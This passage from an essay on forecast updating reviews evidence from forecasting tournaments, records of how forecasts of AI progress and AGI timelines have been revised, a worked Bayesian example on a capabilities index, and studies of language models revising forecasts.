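A further objection comes from a study of business forecasting by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, in which supply-chain experts adjusted the output of statistical models. According to Atanasov and colleagues, small adjustments made the forecasts worse and large ones improved them. They suggest that people may be better at judging how far to trust their own earlier reasoning than how far to trust a model. The business experts may also have made small changes to look attentive.

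A small revision helps when it reflects a small piece of evidence. If a forecaster changes 30% to 32% only to show that they did some work, the change is noise, but a record full of such changes would look just like a careful updater's.

### What forecasters wrote about updating

In the fourth season, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. Chang and colleagues compared the ticks with accuracy. Forecasters ticked A for 1,239 explanations, and the forecasts with those explanations were no more accurate than others (p = 0.948). Only C, for comparison classes, had a significant link to better scores.

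This is weak evidence against the A guideline. Forecasters decided when to tick a box, and they could tick several at once. Forecasts labelled P, for post-mortem analysis, had the worst scores, probably because people conduct post-mortems after something has gone wrong. A similar problem may affect the A if people tick it when events have just overturned their previous forecast. The analysis also treated every explanation as independent, even when the same person had written many of them.

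Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, avoided the self-reporting by using a language model, GPT-4o, to score 55,463 explanations from the same tournament for 60 patterns of reasoning. They then combined the scores in a regression that drops patterns with little predictive value.

One pattern records whether a forecaster mentions how much time is left before the question resolves and uses this in the forecast. It had the second-largest positive weight in the model of forecasters' accuracy over a season, but a weight close to zero in the model of single forecasts. Thinking about deadlines therefore seems to be a better sign of a careful forecaster than of a good individual forecast.

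Mentions of updating or affirming an earlier forecast had almost no weight in either model. But the researchers kept only the first explanation each person gave on a question, when there was usually nothing to update yet. They also removed explanations shorter than ten words, including the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times in the full set of about 425,000.

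Forecasters who more often started from a baseline probability and adjusted it upwards were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.15). Citing Fildes and colleagues, the researchers had predicted that they would be less accurate, because upward adjustments tend to be too optimistic.

Karvetski and colleagues also compared ways of identifying good forecasters, using 990 observations of forecasters across the last three seasons. Accuracy in the previous season was the best predictor, with an average correlation of 0.70. Update size was next at 0.57 (smaller updates went with better scores), followed by the quality of explanations at 0.55 and the number of forecasts per question at 0.52. Update size was a better predictor than the number of forecasts in every season.

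These correlations probably overstate how closely the two updating habits are related to accuracy. The researchers measured the habits and accuracy in the same season, without splitting the questions as Atanasov and colleagues had done. Their accuracy measure also gave more weight to people who answered more questions. Both studies used data from the same tournament, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

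The comparison is more informative for single forecasts, because the researchers scored only the forecast that came with a person's first explanation. Later revisions could not improve that score. Update size had a correlation of 0.13 with accuracy, as did accuracy in the previous season, which fits the view that small updates reflect good first forecasts. The number of forecasts per question had a correlation of 0.09, although the two earlier studies had found no link between how often people forecast and how accurate their first forecasts were. Unlike this study, those two adjusted for other differences between forecasters, such as training.

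## Keeping forecasts about AI current

Half of the tournament's questions closed within 81 days, and the organisers could score them soon afterwards. Many questions about AI stay open for years. Someone who forecasts whether AI will outperform the best human researchers by 2035 may have to wait until 2035 for a score.

An out-of-date forecast is just as wrong on a long question as on a short one, whether or not anyone scores it. But on a long question, the feedback has to come from indicators, such as benchmark scores, company revenue or the length of task an AI system can finish alone. An indicator helps only if the forecaster can estimate how strongly it should change the forecast.

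That link can be weak. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of those questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on those 38 was almost uncorrelated with people's views on the long-term risks. A good record on this year's benchmarks therefore helps little in deciding whose forecast for 2100 to believe.

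### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

The 2022 forecasters gave low probabilities to the AI progress that followed:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
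| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the combined ratio should be much closer to the ratio for a single result.

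The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

More recent forecasts of AI were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 he had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, where he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94% by September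 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July.

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

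Almost everybody underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Assuming a constant hazard over 15 years, that implies only about a 6% chance in the first year.

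Todd's results cover a single period in which one fast trend moved most of the indicators, so they are closer to one large miss than to a dozen separate ones. He mostly compared central estimates with outcomes and did not use a proper scoring rule. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

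### Bad first forecasts and failures to revise

Most of these errors were in first forecasts. The 2022 tournament ended after the forecasts were collected, so participants could not revise them there as language models improved. Their low probabilities are therefore not evidence that they underreacted to news.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast is a useful example because evidence arrived while the question was still open. In August 2025, he forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026, which was reasonable at the time but proved too low. By the end of 2025, the best score was already 40%. Anyone who kept the forecast at 32% after that was failing to revise it.

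He gives two reasons for starting too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who keeps adding the last gain to the current score will repeatedly underestimate such a trend. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

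The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how LEAP also asked the same panellists twice, in mid-2025 and nine months later, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely moved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than that. Some of the individual movement was probably noise, since people moved so far in opposite directions after the same nine months of news. Nobody will know before 2040 whether the average moved far enough.

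### How the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes its forecasts with dates and reasons. One of its leaders, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the 2019 summary of the Good Judgment Project's evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists when he and his colleague Eli Lifland expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates are medians, so each man thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by the date listed.

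| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 came partly from corrections to the group's own model, not only from news.

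They then reversed direction. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Their main evidence was the evaluation group METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he considered necessary from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Listing these changes separately lets a reader accept the measured trend and still doubt the change based on his impression.

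In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the date, one from company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. The medians moved a little earlier, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. The update reports somewhat more confidence because all three methods gave similar dates.

The next revision came less than three months later and was much larger. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

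All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

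Strong evidence can justify a revision this large, but much of this one depends on how much the forecaster trusts METR's estimate of a 1.7-times speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so a forecaster who treats 1.7 as an exact measurement will revise the forecast too much.

Lifland and colleagues also kept only the runs of their old model that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This follows Bayes' rule if the model is sound. But when fewer than 4% of runs match, the result depends on the model's most unusual settings, and so few matches are a reason to doubt the model. They sensibly compared the result with simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They could not establish why the old model had failed.

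### Repeated moves in one direction

Joe Carlsmith's essay on predictable updating applies the rule about expected future forecasts to worry about AI. Someone who expects to be much more worried after seeing very capable AI should be more worried now. Carlsmith thinks people often fail to do this because they don't feel the worry until they see vivid evidence, even when they have already accepted arguments that such evidence would come. On this view, a forecaster who finds each new model alarming, and could have predicted this, has been underreacting.

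The case against reading a run of revisions this way is partly mathematical, and it is especially strong for forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to AGI arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance to 2070, which makes the average date 2046. Evidence that settles the matter has a 60% chance of moving the average 16 years earlier and a 40% chance of moving it 24 years later. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to zero, so the forecaster can stand by 2046 while expecting to move it earlier more often than later.

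The rule doesn't have to hold for the median, the number most people publish. In this example, the median starts at 2030 and can only move later. Carlsmith's test works better on the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI before 2030.

Repeated moves are still some evidence of sluggishness. If half of all forecasters are sluggish, and such runs are twice as common among them as among good forecasters, seeing one should raise the probability that a forecaster is sluggish from 50% to 67%.

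Kokotajlo's median moved earlier until 2022, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which doesn't fit simple underreaction. He may have overreacted to a slow year, or he may have responded sensibly to evidence that changed direction. We can't tell which from a single unresolved question.

### Updating on a new capability score

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a new model sets a record of 174 in November 2026.

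Suppose a forecaster is deciding between the same trend of 14 points a year and a faster trend of 20. Both trends pass through 163 in May 2026, so they reach 170 and 173 in November. The forecaster initially gives the faster trend a 25% chance and assumes that scores are normally distributed around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. All these figures except the 14 are assumed for the example.

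The record was 4 points above one prediction and 1 point above the other, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the faster trend is

exp[(4² − 1²) / (2 × 3²)] ≈ 2.3

This raises the probability of the faster trend from 25% to about 43% (odds of 1/3 to about 0.77). The slower trend predicts a score of 184 by November 2027, and the faster one predicts 193. Averaged over both trends, the chance of a score of at least 190 by then rises from 23% to 38%.

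The assumed noise has a large effect on the answer:

| Assumed standard deviation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the faster trend | Chance of at least 190 in November 2027, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.5 | 68% | 23% → 64% |
| 3 points | 2.3 | 43% | 23% → 38% |
| 5 points | 1.35 | 31% | 27% → 30% |

A forecaster should therefore check how much past scores varied around the trend before deciding how much a score of 174 should change the forecast. Suppose another company's model also scored 174. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance of the faster trend would rise to 64% if the two scores were independent. But if both were high because of some quirk in the index, the second score would add very little evidence.

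### Reviews, triggers and records

The forecaster in the example should review the index regularly, not only when a new record makes the news. Records are more likely when random variation is upward, so a person who checks only then will see too many high scores and too few quiet months. The AI Futures Project plans a review each quarter, although other work delayed the August update.

Some news shouldn't wait for the next review. It is better to write down in advance what would count and how much it would change the forecast, because that makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome score later. Under the same assumptions as before, the slower trend predicts a score of 177 for May 2027 and the faster trend predicts 183. A score of 180 would favour neither, so the chance of the faster trend should stay at 43%. If the variation in May is independent of that in November, the chance should rise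 to 85% at a score of 183 and fall to 9% at 177.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, did something similar with METR's time horizon. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. That did not happen. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 historically, so progress was faster than usual but slower than those arguments had suggested.

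A dated record should include the exact question, the probability and the reasons for each change. The exact wording of the question is especially important because a later date for one milestone can look like a change of mind about another. The AI Futures Project's headline forecasts, for example, have covered AGI, automated coding and superhuman research at different times. The group also complained that several newspapers had exaggerated how far its views had moved by comparing its earlier most likely year with a later median.

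The record also lets forecasters check a forecast before the final answer is known. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Early grades like this one need revising too. With more data they later raised the figure to about 75%, and by August the group's estimate was 70–90%.

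Sometimes a forecaster has to start again. If the index reached 190 in May 2027, Bayes' rule would put almost all the probability on the faster trend, even though that trend gave only a 1% chance of a score so high. This is because the rule only divides probability among the explanations already listed. The forecaster should then make a fresh estimate, preferably before looking at the old one, and consider new explanations. The preference for small steps comes mainly from questions on which the status quo held, so it shouldn't prevent a large revision here.

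### Can language models do the revising?

Keeping forecasts on dozens of long-running questions current is tedious, so it is an obvious job for a language model. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested this with 1,613 pairs of a news item and a question from the forecasting site Metaculus. They had a model forecast each question as of the day it opened, then again with the date of the news item and a snippet from it. They then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

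The models changed their forecasts much less than the crowd did. Yuan and colleagues write in their summary that models often moved in the right direction, but in their detailed results they describe agreement on direction as low. Models trained to reason before answering did better than the others.

The design probably exaggerates how little the models responded. The crowd's change reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model saw one snippet. One of the two confidence measures was a whole number from 1 to 10, so a model could not use it to express a revision of 3 percentage points. The researchers tested only small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones.

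Newer systems forecast much better. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) revised his view that language models could not compete with the best humans, partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. These results concern accuracy, and a system that is accurate on the day it answers may not be good at maintaining a forecast for months.

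*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) deals with revision more directly. The agent searches the web and periodically writes down its current probabilities, the evidence so far, what it has searched for and what it still needs to find out. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from its notes. During training, another model graded the reasoning at each stage, including whether the evidence justified each change in probability. The agent could earn full marks for leaving a forecast unchanged if it had found no reason to revise it.

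The agent's forecasts generally improved between its first notes and its last. On 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the best trained version had a Brier score of 0.147 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the human benchmark. Even without training, keeping notes improved the underlying model's score from 0.221 to 0.193.

The agent made all these revisions within a single research session, as it found more information about a question. Chai and colleagues did not test whether it would detect new evidence weeks later, or lower a forecast at the right speed as time passed and nothing happened. In a sample of 150 runs by advanced agents, they found that runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them, which is a good reason to keep checking the agents' reasoning.
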